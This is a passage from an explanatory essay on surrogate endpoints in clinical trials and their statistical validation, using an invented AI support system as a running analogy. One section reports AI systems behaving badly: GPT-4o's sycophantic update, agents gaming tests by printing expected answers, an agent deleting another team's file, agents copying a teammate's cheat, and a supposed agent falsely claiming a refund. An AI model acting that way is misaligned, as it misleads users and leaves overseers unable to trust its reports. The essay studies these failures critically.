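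CAST must have involved an effect of this kind. If the extra beats had only been a by-product of damaged heart muscle, the two groups would have died at similar rates after the drugs suppressed them. Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanism was unknown. A common explanation since then is that the drugs slow electrical signals in damaged muscle, which can start the dangerous rhythms.

Fleming and DeMets also allowed for the opposite error, in which a treatment helps in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Their example was interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells fail to kill bacteria. Doctors expected the drug to restore the cells' production of superoxide, a chemical the cells use to kill bacteria. In a trial of 128 patients, it had no detectable effect on superoxide, but only 14 of 63 treated patients had a serious infection,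 compared with 30 of 65 on placebo. Handle time similarly misses the benefit to customers when an assistant spares them a wait in a queue.

### Cholesterol under two kinds of drug

The same surrogate can be a good guide for one treatment and a bad one for another. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol into artery walls, and people with more of it have more heart attacks. Statins lower LDL. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, researchers randomly assigned 4,444 people with heart disease to simvastatin or a placebo. The drug cut LDL cholesterol by 35%, and over about five years 182 people in the simvastatin group died, compared with 256 in the placebo group. Later statin trials also found fewer heart attacks and strokes.

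Pfizer's drug torcetrapib looked even more promising because it lowered LDL and also raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Higher HDL goes with a lower risk of heart disease. The ILLUMINATE trial, published in 2007, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk who were all taking a statin, and gave half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. But 93 people in that group died, compared with 59 in the statin-only group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug.

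Both drugs lowered LDL cholesterol, so the surrogate can't account for the difference. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and affected hormones that regulate salt. The blood pressure alone probably doesn't explain the deaths, since a change of that size altered the risk of stroke by only about 13% in the pooled trials described earlier. Statins had a record of trials that counted deaths and heart attacks as well as cholesterol, which torcetrapib lacked until ILLUMINATE. A surrogate that can be trusted for one type of treatment therefore can't be assumed to be reliable for another. Similarly, a closure rate that tracked solved problems when a firm used a scripted bot may not track them once the firm installs a language model that can talk customers out of asking for a human.

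### The surrogate paradox

CAST is an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In an invented example, a firm randomly assigns users of its support service to its old or new system, and experts later check every case.

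| Per 100 users | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed without escalation | 60 | 80 |
| Solved among closed chats | 54 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Chats escalated to a human | 40 | 20 |
| Solved among escalated chats | 24 (60%) | 9 (45%) |
| Solved in all | 78 | 69 |

Under both systems, the share of problems solved is 30 percentage points higher in closed chats than in escalated ones. The new system closes 20 more chats per 100 users. An analyst who had only the old system's records and the new closure rate would predict 80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.60 = 84 solved problems per 100 users, a gain of 6. The true result is 69, a loss of 9.

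At least two explanations of what went wrong fit the table. The new system may do worse work throughout, giving less accurate answers and passing poorer notes to human agents, which lowers every user's chance of a solution by 15 points. The gain of 6 from additional closures would then only partly offset the loss of 15.

Or perhaps the answers are as good as before, and the whole loss comes from the 20 users whom the new system keeps from reaching a human. The 60 users whose chats would have closed anyway might still get 54 problems solved, and the 20 who still escalate might get 9 solved, as before. The other 20 would then have 6 problems solved (60 − 54), down from the 15 that human agents would have solved (24 − 9). On this account, closing a chat never helped anyone, and closed chats did well under the old system because they contained the easy questions.

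The firm would retrain the assistant if the answers had become worse, and make it easier to reach a human if the second account were right. The firm can't tell from the closure rate which repair it needs, or that it needs one.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

The statisticians who named the paradox in 2007 also looked for conditions under which it can't occur, and the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele extended that work in 2013. The idea is easiest to follow for users of a single type, meaning users with equally hard problems, equal patience and so on. For them, the change in the chance of a solution splits into two parts:

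change in solutions = direct effect + (rise in closures × benefit of closing)

The direct effect is how much the new system changes users' chances other than by changing whether their chats close. The benefit of closing is how much better off a user is when the chat closes than when it escalates. In the table's first account, where the new system does worse work for everyone and the users are otherwise alike, the sum is −15 + (0.20 × 30) = −9.

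If the direct effect, the rise in closures and the benefit of closing are all zero or positive for every type of user, the total effect can't be negative for any type. The average effect then can't be negative either, which rules out the paradox. This requirement is strict because all three must be zero or positive within each type, not just overall.

VanderWeele turned this into three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises for researchers choosing a new surrogate. Might the treatment harm people in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate? Might something else, such as the problems being easy, explain why a better surrogate goes with a better outcome? And might the people whose surrogate the treatment changes be different from the people whom such a change helps?

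The last possibility is that closing chats helps users on average but harms those whose chats the new system closes. Suppose half of a firm's users write at night, when no human is available, and closing the chat raises their chance of a solution from 50% to 90%. The other half have billing disputes, and closing the chat lowers their chance from 90% to 70%. Closing helps by 10 points on average. But if the new system closes 20 more chats per 100 users, all of them billing disputes, it solves 4 fewer problems (20 × 0.2). Even if experiments had shown that closing helps on average and that the new system closes more chats, the firm would have been wrong to conclude that the system solves more problems.

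These conditions are hard to check. A firm rarely knows what type each user is, since the log doesn't record patience or the true difficulty of a problem. An A/B test randomises which system users get but not whether their chats close, so a hidden factor that affects both closure and benefit could still distort the comparison between closed and escalated chats, a problem called confounding. To rule out a harmful direct effect, the firm would have to show that nothing else about the new system matters, and a new language model changes almost everything about a conversation. The retinal biomarkers paper describes answering VanderWeele's questions as a subjective assessment. If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate, but they haven't proved that it is reliable.

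*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can test with observed data alone. This is progress, but a firm would still need some observations of the outcome itself to link it to the proxy, and many firms have never collected any. Statisticians have also developed criteria for single trials, beginning with Prentice's, and methods that compare effects across many trials.

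### When the proxy becomes the target

In the examples so far, the treatment disrupted the link between the proxy and the benefit by accident. Drugs don't adapt to the endpoint that a trial measures, but developers train AI systems to score well on particular measures, which makes that link much more likely to fail.

Selection alone makes a proxy less informative. Suppose a firm tries many versions of an assistant, and charm and correctness are unrelated but contribute equally to the variation in ratings. If the best-rated version scores 6 points above average, only about 3 of those points are likely to reflect correctness. That version is still better than average, but by less than its rating suggests. Training can have a worse effect because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including replies that gain approval at the expense of correctness.

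OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so that training made highly rated kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

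OpenAI tested the model before release. The model generally scored well offline, on stored test cases, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to launch based on the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

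The A/B test was a weak safeguard partly because OpenAI used similar measures for training and for checking. Its tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained towards approval should do well on a test of approval, so a good result added little evidence that users were better off. The experts' doubts were vaguer but came from a different source. OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid closer attention to them, and committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice users come to regret, but users can also stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

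OpenAI didn't publish the size of the A/B result or a test that isolated the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed. The episode shows that even at a company with good data and several layers of testing, proxies can improve while the product gets worse for users.

AI agents can also exploit a measure while they work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI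 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A measure of free disk space would have recorded this as a success. The rates are also imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance.

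How a firm describes success to its agents also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

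None of these experiments tested customer service agents, and the rates would probably differ there, but the conditions for the problem exist in support work. An agent trained to satisfy an AI judge that reads only the transcript, as Zendesk's does, could learn to write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Counts of cheating may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

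### How much larger effects on surrogates tend to be

CAST and torcetrapib are extreme cases, and most surrogates don't conceal an increase in deaths. A more common risk is that a surrogate makes a modest benefit look large. In a 2013 study, Ciani, Taylor and other researchers searched the randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. They compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 that directly measured something patients care about.

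The team expressed each trial's result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment. A value of 1 means no effect, and smaller values mean more benefit. The average was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. If half of untreated patients had a bad outcome, about 34% of treated patients would have one at an odds ratio of 0.51, and about 43% at 0.76. The team estimated the ratio between the odds ratios of the two sets of trials at 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.01. The estimate was nearly the same, 1.46, after the team adjusted for differences between the trials.

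The ratio of 1.47 compares groups of trials that tested different treatments for different diseases, so it doesn't describe what happens when researchers measure both outcomes for the same drug. Dividing every proxy result by 1.47 would therefore be a mistake. We would also expect some of the gap even with valid surrogates. A drug can halve a laboratory reading far more easily than it can halve deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that outcomes such as survival often reflect many factors, which reduces the effect that any one treatment is likely to have on them.

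Selective publication may also contribute to the gap. The surrogate trials were smaller, with a median of 371 patients against 741, and small trials tend to reach leading journals when their results are striking. But the two groups had a similar risk of bias in their methods, so poor conduct doesn't seem to explain the gap.

A fairer test would compare a drug's effect on a surrogate with the same drug's effect on a patient-relevant outcome. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* attempted this for drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of surrogates. The effects were again larger in the original surrogate trials. But the researchers found only three later trials with patient-relevant outcomes, and such trials seldom tested exactly the same treatment against the same control.

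This evidence gives more reason to doubt the size of an improvement a company claims than its direction. A 40% improvement in a proxy may well accompany some benefit to users, but there is little reason to expect that benefit to be close to 40%, and the company can't tell how large it is without measuring solved problems. Medical researchers often fail to address this problem too. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which only a third of those with a surrogate as their main outcome discussed whether it was valid.

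## How medicine tests a surrogate, in one trial and across many

Testing a surrogate requires trials that recorded both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Researchers can use a single trial to check whether the change in the surrogate accounts for the change in the true endpoint. With many trials, they can also check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most helped patients most. Evidence from many trials is more convincing but much harder to collect, and statisticians began with the single trial.

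### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a valid surrogate. Under his definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write this with three symbols. Z is the treatment a person received, S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. The expression f(T∣Z) means the distribution of T among people who received a given treatment. The definition is then

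f(S∣Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T∣Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. Checking this directly would take many trials, so statisticians use four criteria that they can apply to a single trial. The last column shows how the criteria apply to the invented support system from the previous section, assuming an experiment large enough that we can ignore chance.

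| Criterion | In symbols | Invented support system |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S∣Z) ≠ f(S) | Met: 80% of chats close under the new system, 60% under the old |
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | f(T∣Z) ≠ f(T) | Met: 69% of problems solved, against 78% |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | f(T∣S) ≠ f(T) | Met: 81% solved in closed chats, 55% in escalated ones |
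| Given the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference | f(T∣S, Z) = f(T∣S) | Not met: 75% solved in closed chats under the new system, 90% under the old |

Any sensible candidate will meet the third criterion, so the test depends mostly on the fourth. If the fourth held, a closed chat would be equally likely to contain a solved problem under both systems, and the same would be true of an escalated chat. The new system could then change the number of solved problems only by changing how many chats close, and a firm could calculate the effect from the closure rate. But closed chats are less often solved under the new system, so that calculation gives the wrong answer.

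The criteria are hard to use in practice. The second requires a clear effect on the true endpoint, but researchers who have found one no longer need a surrogate for that trial. The fourth requires them to show that no effect remains, and a statistical test can't prove that an effect is absent. With only 50 users on each system, the gap between 90% and 75% would not be statistically significant, so a poor proxy could seem to pass because the experiment was small. The criteria are also equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are yes-or-no outcomes.

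Prentice didn't intend his criteria as a routine checklist. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) quotes his later comment that an early surrogate gives direct information about a later endpoint "only in very special circumstances".

### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and two colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a quantity, the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

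proportion explained = (β − βₛ) ÷ β

Here β is the treatment's total effect on the true endpoint, and βₛ is the effect that remains when researchers compare people with the same surrogate value. The proportion is 1 if no effect remains and 0 if βₛ equals β.

This quantity can be negative, so it isn't a true proportion despite its name. In the support example, the new system lowers the solution rate by 9 points overall and by 15 points among chats with the same ending, so the surrogate "explains" (−9 + 15) ÷ −9 = −67% of the effect. The result is negative because the extra closures predict a gain of 6 points, while the total effect is a loss.

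The estimate is also unstable when β is close to zero, because β is the denominator. This is common, since researchers often want a surrogate because the effect on the true endpoint is hard to detect. If the surrogate predicts the true endpoint more strongly under one treatment than the other, no single βₛ exists.

In 1998 Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs proposed two replacements. The relative effect, β ÷ α, is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint among people on the same treatment. For the support system, the relative effect is −9 ÷ 20 = −0.45 and the adjusted association is about 0.3.

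Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, derive the link between the three measures:

proportion explained = λ × adjusted association ÷ relative effect

The factor λ is the spread of the true endpoint divided by the spread of the surrogate, each measured within treatment groups. The proportion explained combines the association, which describes individuals, with the relative effect, which describes the treatment, so a reader can't tell which one produced a high or low value.

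Buyse and colleagues calculated all three measures for two diseases. In advanced ovarian cancer, they used the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival, drawing on two trials of chemotherapy with and without the drug adriamycin. In age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys sight, they used the change in vision after six months as a surrogate for the change after a year, in a trial of interferon-α. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

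| Measure | Ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion explained | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) |
| Relative effect | 0.65 (0.36 to 0.95) | 1.51 (−0.46 to 3.49) |
| Adjusted association | 0.94 (0.94 to 0.95) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81) |

In the eye trial, the surrogate might explain anywhere from none to all of the treatment effect. The adjusted association is far more precise in both diseases because every patient contributes a pair of measurements, whereas the other two measures depend on a treatment effect that the trial could barely detect.

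Using the ovarian figures to predict a new drug's effect on survival requires assuming that the effects on progression and survival always keep the same ratio. Under that assumption, the relative effect of 0.65 would predict that a drug that raised the logarithm of time to progression by 0.20 would raise the logarithm of survival by 0.13. The only evidence for the ratio is a single pair of effects. Another drug might delay progression without extending life at all, and we couldn't tell from this comparison.

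### From one trial to many

With several trials, researchers can check whether the ratio holds. The method that Buyse and colleagues proposed in 2000 has two stages. In the first, they estimate both treatment effects separately in each trial. For patient j in trial i,

Sᵢⱼ = mᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = kᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Z is 0 for the control treatment and 1 for the new one. mᵢ and kᵢ are the average outcomes without the new treatment, αᵢ and βᵢ are its effects, and the last terms are each patient's deviation from their group's average. The second stage fits a line that predicts βᵢ from αᵢ, with one point per trial. A fuller version also uses mᵢ as a predictor.

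The model gives two measures of validity, each between 0 and 1. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between eᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ. It is high if patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also do better than their group on the true endpoint. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. It is high if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint.

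The individual-level measure can be high while the trial-level measure is close to zero. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if a pathologist then finds no remaining cancer in the removed tissue, they have had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse, death and similar events. Yet trial-level R² was only 0.03, with an interval from 0 to 0.25, so how much a drug raised the response rate gave almost no information about how much it reduced later events. The ASCO Post's *Reevaluating Pathologic Complete Response as a Surrogate for Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports that a review of randomised trials found no trial-level association in that cancer either.

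Direct effects and confounding, described in the previous section, can both produce this pattern. Another cause, which Buyse, Saad and colleagues consider arguably more important, is that doctors act on the surrogate. They may give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose cancer didn't fully respond. If those drugs work, a treatment with a low response rate can have the same survival as one with a high rate, because more of its patients received them. This can hide the trial-level association even if the surrogate lies on the causal path from treatment to survival.

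A surrogate that poorly predicts individual patients' outcomes may still predict a treatment's effect. One person's blood pressure predicts little about whether they will have a stroke within a few years, because most people with high blood pressure won't. Averages over thousands of patients are much more stable, so a drug's effect on average blood pressure could still predict its effect on the stroke rate.

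Statisticians have disagreed about how much the individual-level association matters. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues thought that a measure with a low individual-level R² was unlikely to be a good surrogate even if its trial-level R² was 1. In 2004, Alonso and colleagues, a group with some of the same members, wrote that such a measure could still be very promising. The later view is more convincing if the purpose is to judge a treatment, since that requires predicting an average effect. But a doctor who wants to predict how one patient will fare needs the individual-level association.

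### How large an effect on the surrogate is large enough

Even a high trial-level R² doesn't guarantee useful predictions. Suppose that five trials have measured a treatment's effect on both endpoints, in percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

| Trial | Effect on surrogate | Effect on true endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 6 |

The best-fitting line is −0.6 + 0.6x, where x is the effect on the surrogate, and R² is 0.8. A sixth trial that measured only the surrogate could use this line to predict the effect on the true endpoint. But the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.1, and five points don't fix the line precisely. The 95% prediction interval, which allows for both problems, is

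−0.6 + 0.6x ± 3.18 × 1.10 × √(1 + 1/5 + (x − 6)²/40)

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96 because the scatter itself is uncertain with so few trials.

| Effect on surrogate in the new trial | Predicted true effect | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | −2.2 to 5.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 to 7.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.0 to 9.8 |

The interval excludes zero only when the effect on the surrogate is above about 7.5. This value is called the surrogate threshold effect, a measure that Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed in 2006. A new treatment that improves the surrogate by 6 points probably helps, but the data are compatible with slight harm. Three of the five original trials had surrogate effects below the threshold, although all five found a benefit on the true endpoint.

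With unlimited trials and the same scatter, the threshold would fall only to about 4.6, because treatments would still differ in ways that the surrogate doesn't capture. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describe the two values, with limited and unlimited trials, as a surrogate's practical and potential validity. Both calculations assume that the new trial's effect on the surrogate is known exactly. A real trial only estimates that effect, so the true uncertainty is larger still.

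The ovarian cancer data show the same problem. Buyse and colleagues found a trial-level R² of about 0.94 using all four available trials, with hospitals as separate units in the two larger ones. They then predicted the effect on survival for eight of these units, and none of the predictions differed significantly from zero. For a trial with 274 patients, the model predicted 19% longer survival, with an interval from roughly 8% shorter to 53% longer. Observed survival was 15% longer, so the prediction was close, but on its own it would not have shown that the treatment worked.

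### A validation that depended on how researchers grouped the data

Molenberghs and colleagues used data from five trials that compared risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, with older antipsychotics. They tested whether a 30-item symptom scale could replace the treating doctor's overall judgement of improvement, which they took as the true endpoint.

Trial-level R² was 0.96 when Molenberghs and colleagues used the five trials as the units of analysis, but 0.59 when they grouped the patients by the 176 investigators who had treated them. The higher figure is much less reliable than it looks, because that version of the model had two predictors, and with two predictors and five points, R² would average 0.5 even if the effects were unrelated. The investigator analysis also had a weakness, since some investigators treated only two patients. Individual-level R² was also only about 0.5, and Molenberghs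 and colleagues concluded that the scale was not a promising surrogate.

In the eye trial, 36 centres had treated patients with both interferon-α and placebo, so Buyse and colleagues could use centres as the units of analysis. They found a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48, and judged both too low, even though the surrogate was the same eye test given only six months earlier. The single-trial measures had been inconclusive for the same data, so the change of method gave a clearer answer.

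### The record in cancer

Cancer researchers have tested more surrogates against survival than researchers in most other fields. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, a 2015 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, collected 65 trial-level correlations from 36 articles.

| Correlation with effect on survival | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (r up to 0.7) | 34 | 52% |
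| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 16 | 25% |
| High (0.85 or more) | 15 | 23% |

A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49, so in about half of the analyses the surrogate accounted for less than half of the variation in survival effects. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) reports that six of the 15 high correlations concerned treatment after surgery, six cancer that had spread to other organs, and three locally advanced cancer.

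Most of the analyses used only published trials, so they may overstate the correlations if trials with disappointing survival results are less likely to be published. Only five of the 36 articles tried to include unpublished trials, and even those five obtained data from just 352 of 684 eligible trials.

Later work has found no improvement. *Surrogates and missing data in cancer trials* (Heneghan, 2019) describes a newer review of 78 studies covering 89 settings, in which 12% of the correlations were high and 38% were low. The share of high correlations was about the same, 11%, among studies published after 2015. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) looked at measures of tumour shrinkage in 20 types of cancer and found that the strength of their association with survival varied widely, with no clear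 pattern by cancer type.

Regulators have often relied on surrogates that nobody had tested in this way. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined 55 FDA cancer drug approvals based on a surrogate. For 25 of them, the researchers found no formal analysis of how strongly the surrogate correlated with survival. Only 19 had the most rigorous type of analysis, and the correlation was low in 12 of those, medium in four and high in three.

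A correlation coefficient doesn't show how good the underlying evidence is. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), published in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, proposes a grading system that accounts for the quality of that evidence. Each analysis receives a letter, A or B, for the quality of its data source, and points for other features. The trial-level association earns up to 8 points, the number of trials up to 4, and the individual-level association up to 2. The remaining points depend on how similar the patients' disease stages were and how uniformly the trials defined the endpoints.

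The researchers applied the system to 39 analyses of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. The grades ranged from B6 to A23.

| Surrogate | Setting | Grades | Median trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival (time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) | Stage II and III colon cancer | A18 or better | 0.92 |
| Progression-free survival (time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) | Cancer that has spread | B6 to A15 | 0.55 |
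| Response rate (share of patients whose tumours shrink) | Cancer that has spread | B6 to A13 | 0.33 |

Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence. Some of its agreement with overall survival is automatic, because a death counts as an event in both measures. But a death also counts as an event in progression-free survival, which did much worse, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

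### Validity for a disease and a class of treatment

A surrogate can also lose its validity when treatment changes. Buyse, Saad and colleagues compare two analyses of progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The older one covered ten trials with 1,744 patients, from a time when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only option after the first treatment failed. Its trial-level R² was 0.98. The later analysis covered 22 trials with 16,762 patients and had an R² of 0.46, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

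The disease and the name of the endpoint had stayed the same. One plausible reason for the fall is that patients whose cancer progressed could now receive other effective drugs, so their survival depended more on those later drugs and less on how long the first one had held the cancer back. The new drugs may also have affected survival in ways the old ones didn't.

The two R² values therefore describe how particular treatments affected both endpoints at a particular time. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a paper on prostate cancer drugs, recommends validating a surrogate separately for each drug class and each line of treatment (whether patients receive the drug first or after others have failed).

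Following this advice usually leaves researchers with a small, narrow set of trials, which gives no information about anything outside that set. Buyse and colleagues argued that variety among trials is an advantage. If the relationship between the two effects stays the same across different patients, designs and drugs, there is more reason to expect it to hold for the next drug. If it varies, as it did in colorectal cancer, researchers need to find out where it holds.

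Statistics can't settle whether a drug with a new mechanism will follow the same pattern as earlier drugs. Buyse and colleagues call the assumption that it will a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biological knowledge. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, so even a well-reasoned biological argument can fail badly. The case for a surrogate is therefore strongest when the new treatment works the same way as the treatments researchers used to validate the surrogate.

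### The dispute over cut-offs

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses new treatments for the public health system, classifies correlations by fixed cutoffs, described in *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors* (Ciani, Cantrell and Davis, 2014). A correlation is high only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, low only if the upper end is 0.7 or less, and medium otherwise. Prasad's review applied the same two cutoffs to the estimate itself, which is a much easier test to pass.

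The difference matters most when there are few trials. In the five-trial example, the correlation is 0.89, which Prasad's review would have classed as high. But its confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.99, so IQWiG would class it as medium.

Even some of the best-supported surrogates fail IQWiG's test. For disease-free survival in early breast cancers with high levels of the protein HER2, Buyse, Saad and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.85 from eight trials with 21,480 patients, and consider it a good surrogate. The lower end of the confidence interval is 0.67, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, just below IQWiG's limit. Rejecting this surrogate would mean waiting much longer for trial results, because it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die.

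Other researchers apply much looser standards. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* describes a correlation of 0.71 in breast cancer trials as strong, despite an interval of 0.20 to 0.89. The surrogate accounts for only about half of the variation in survival effects. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets no threshold. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 of its cancer appraisals and found 37 surrogates, only six of which came with any measure of association.

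Scoring systems can also rate the same study differently. Ciani and colleagues applied three of them to 31 analyses of advanced cancers. Four studies of colorectal cancer gave acceptable evidence under IQWiG's rule but lost points under another system because they covered too narrow a range of treatments.

A fixed cut-off prevents a drug company from arguing for a lower standard once it knows its own result. Molenberghs and colleagues still prefer to leave room for clinical judgement, which is reasonable because how much certainty a decision needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. The surrogate threshold effect also avoids some of the difficulty. With it, a modest R² can support a conclusion if the effect on the surrogate is large enough, but even a high R² can't if the effect is very small. Someone still has to decide how confident the prediction must be, but readers can compare the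 resulting number directly with the effect a trial reports.

### Causal alternatives

Some statisticians object that all these methods rely on correlation, whereas a surrogate should be part of the causal chain from treatment to outcome. One alternative is principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002. It groups people by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment, then compares true outcomes between treatments within each group.

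The support example shows both the appeal and the difficulty of the idea. Suppose that no chat that closes under the old system would escalate under the new one. Users then fall into three groups. The table gives the number of problems solved under each system for the previous section's two explanations, that everyone gets worse answers or that users are kept from reaching a human.

| Users per 100 | Worse answers | Kept from a human |
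|---|---|---|
| 60 whose chats close under both systems | 54 → 45 | 54 → 54 |
| 20 whose chats close only under the new system | 12 → 15 | 15 → 6 |
| 20 whose chats escalate under both systems | 12 → 9 | 9 → 9 |
| All | 78 → 69 | 78 → 69 |

If the firm knew each user's group, it could see which explanation was right, because only worse answers would harm the users whose chats would end the same way under both systems. But each user uses only one system, so nobody can observe the groups. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by making assumptions that the trial can't test.

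Using many trials avoids part of this problem. Randomisation makes each trial's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint causal, so comparisons across trials are between causal effects, though these are averages rather than effects on individuals. Molenberghs and colleagues report that, under broad conditions, a surrogate that does well at both the individual and trial levels across many trials is also acceptable by causal standards.

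A more recent criticism concerns the trial-level correlation. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated trials of cancer screening that used the number of cancers found at an advanced stage as the surrogate. The surrogate was perfect in one set of simulations, where all of screening's effect on deaths came from reducing advanced cancers, and worthless in another, where screening reduced advanced cancers without preventing any deaths.

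| Simulated trials | Average correlation, perfect surrogate | Average correlation, worthless surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Prostate cancer, short follow-up | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| All cancers | 0.61 | 0.41 |

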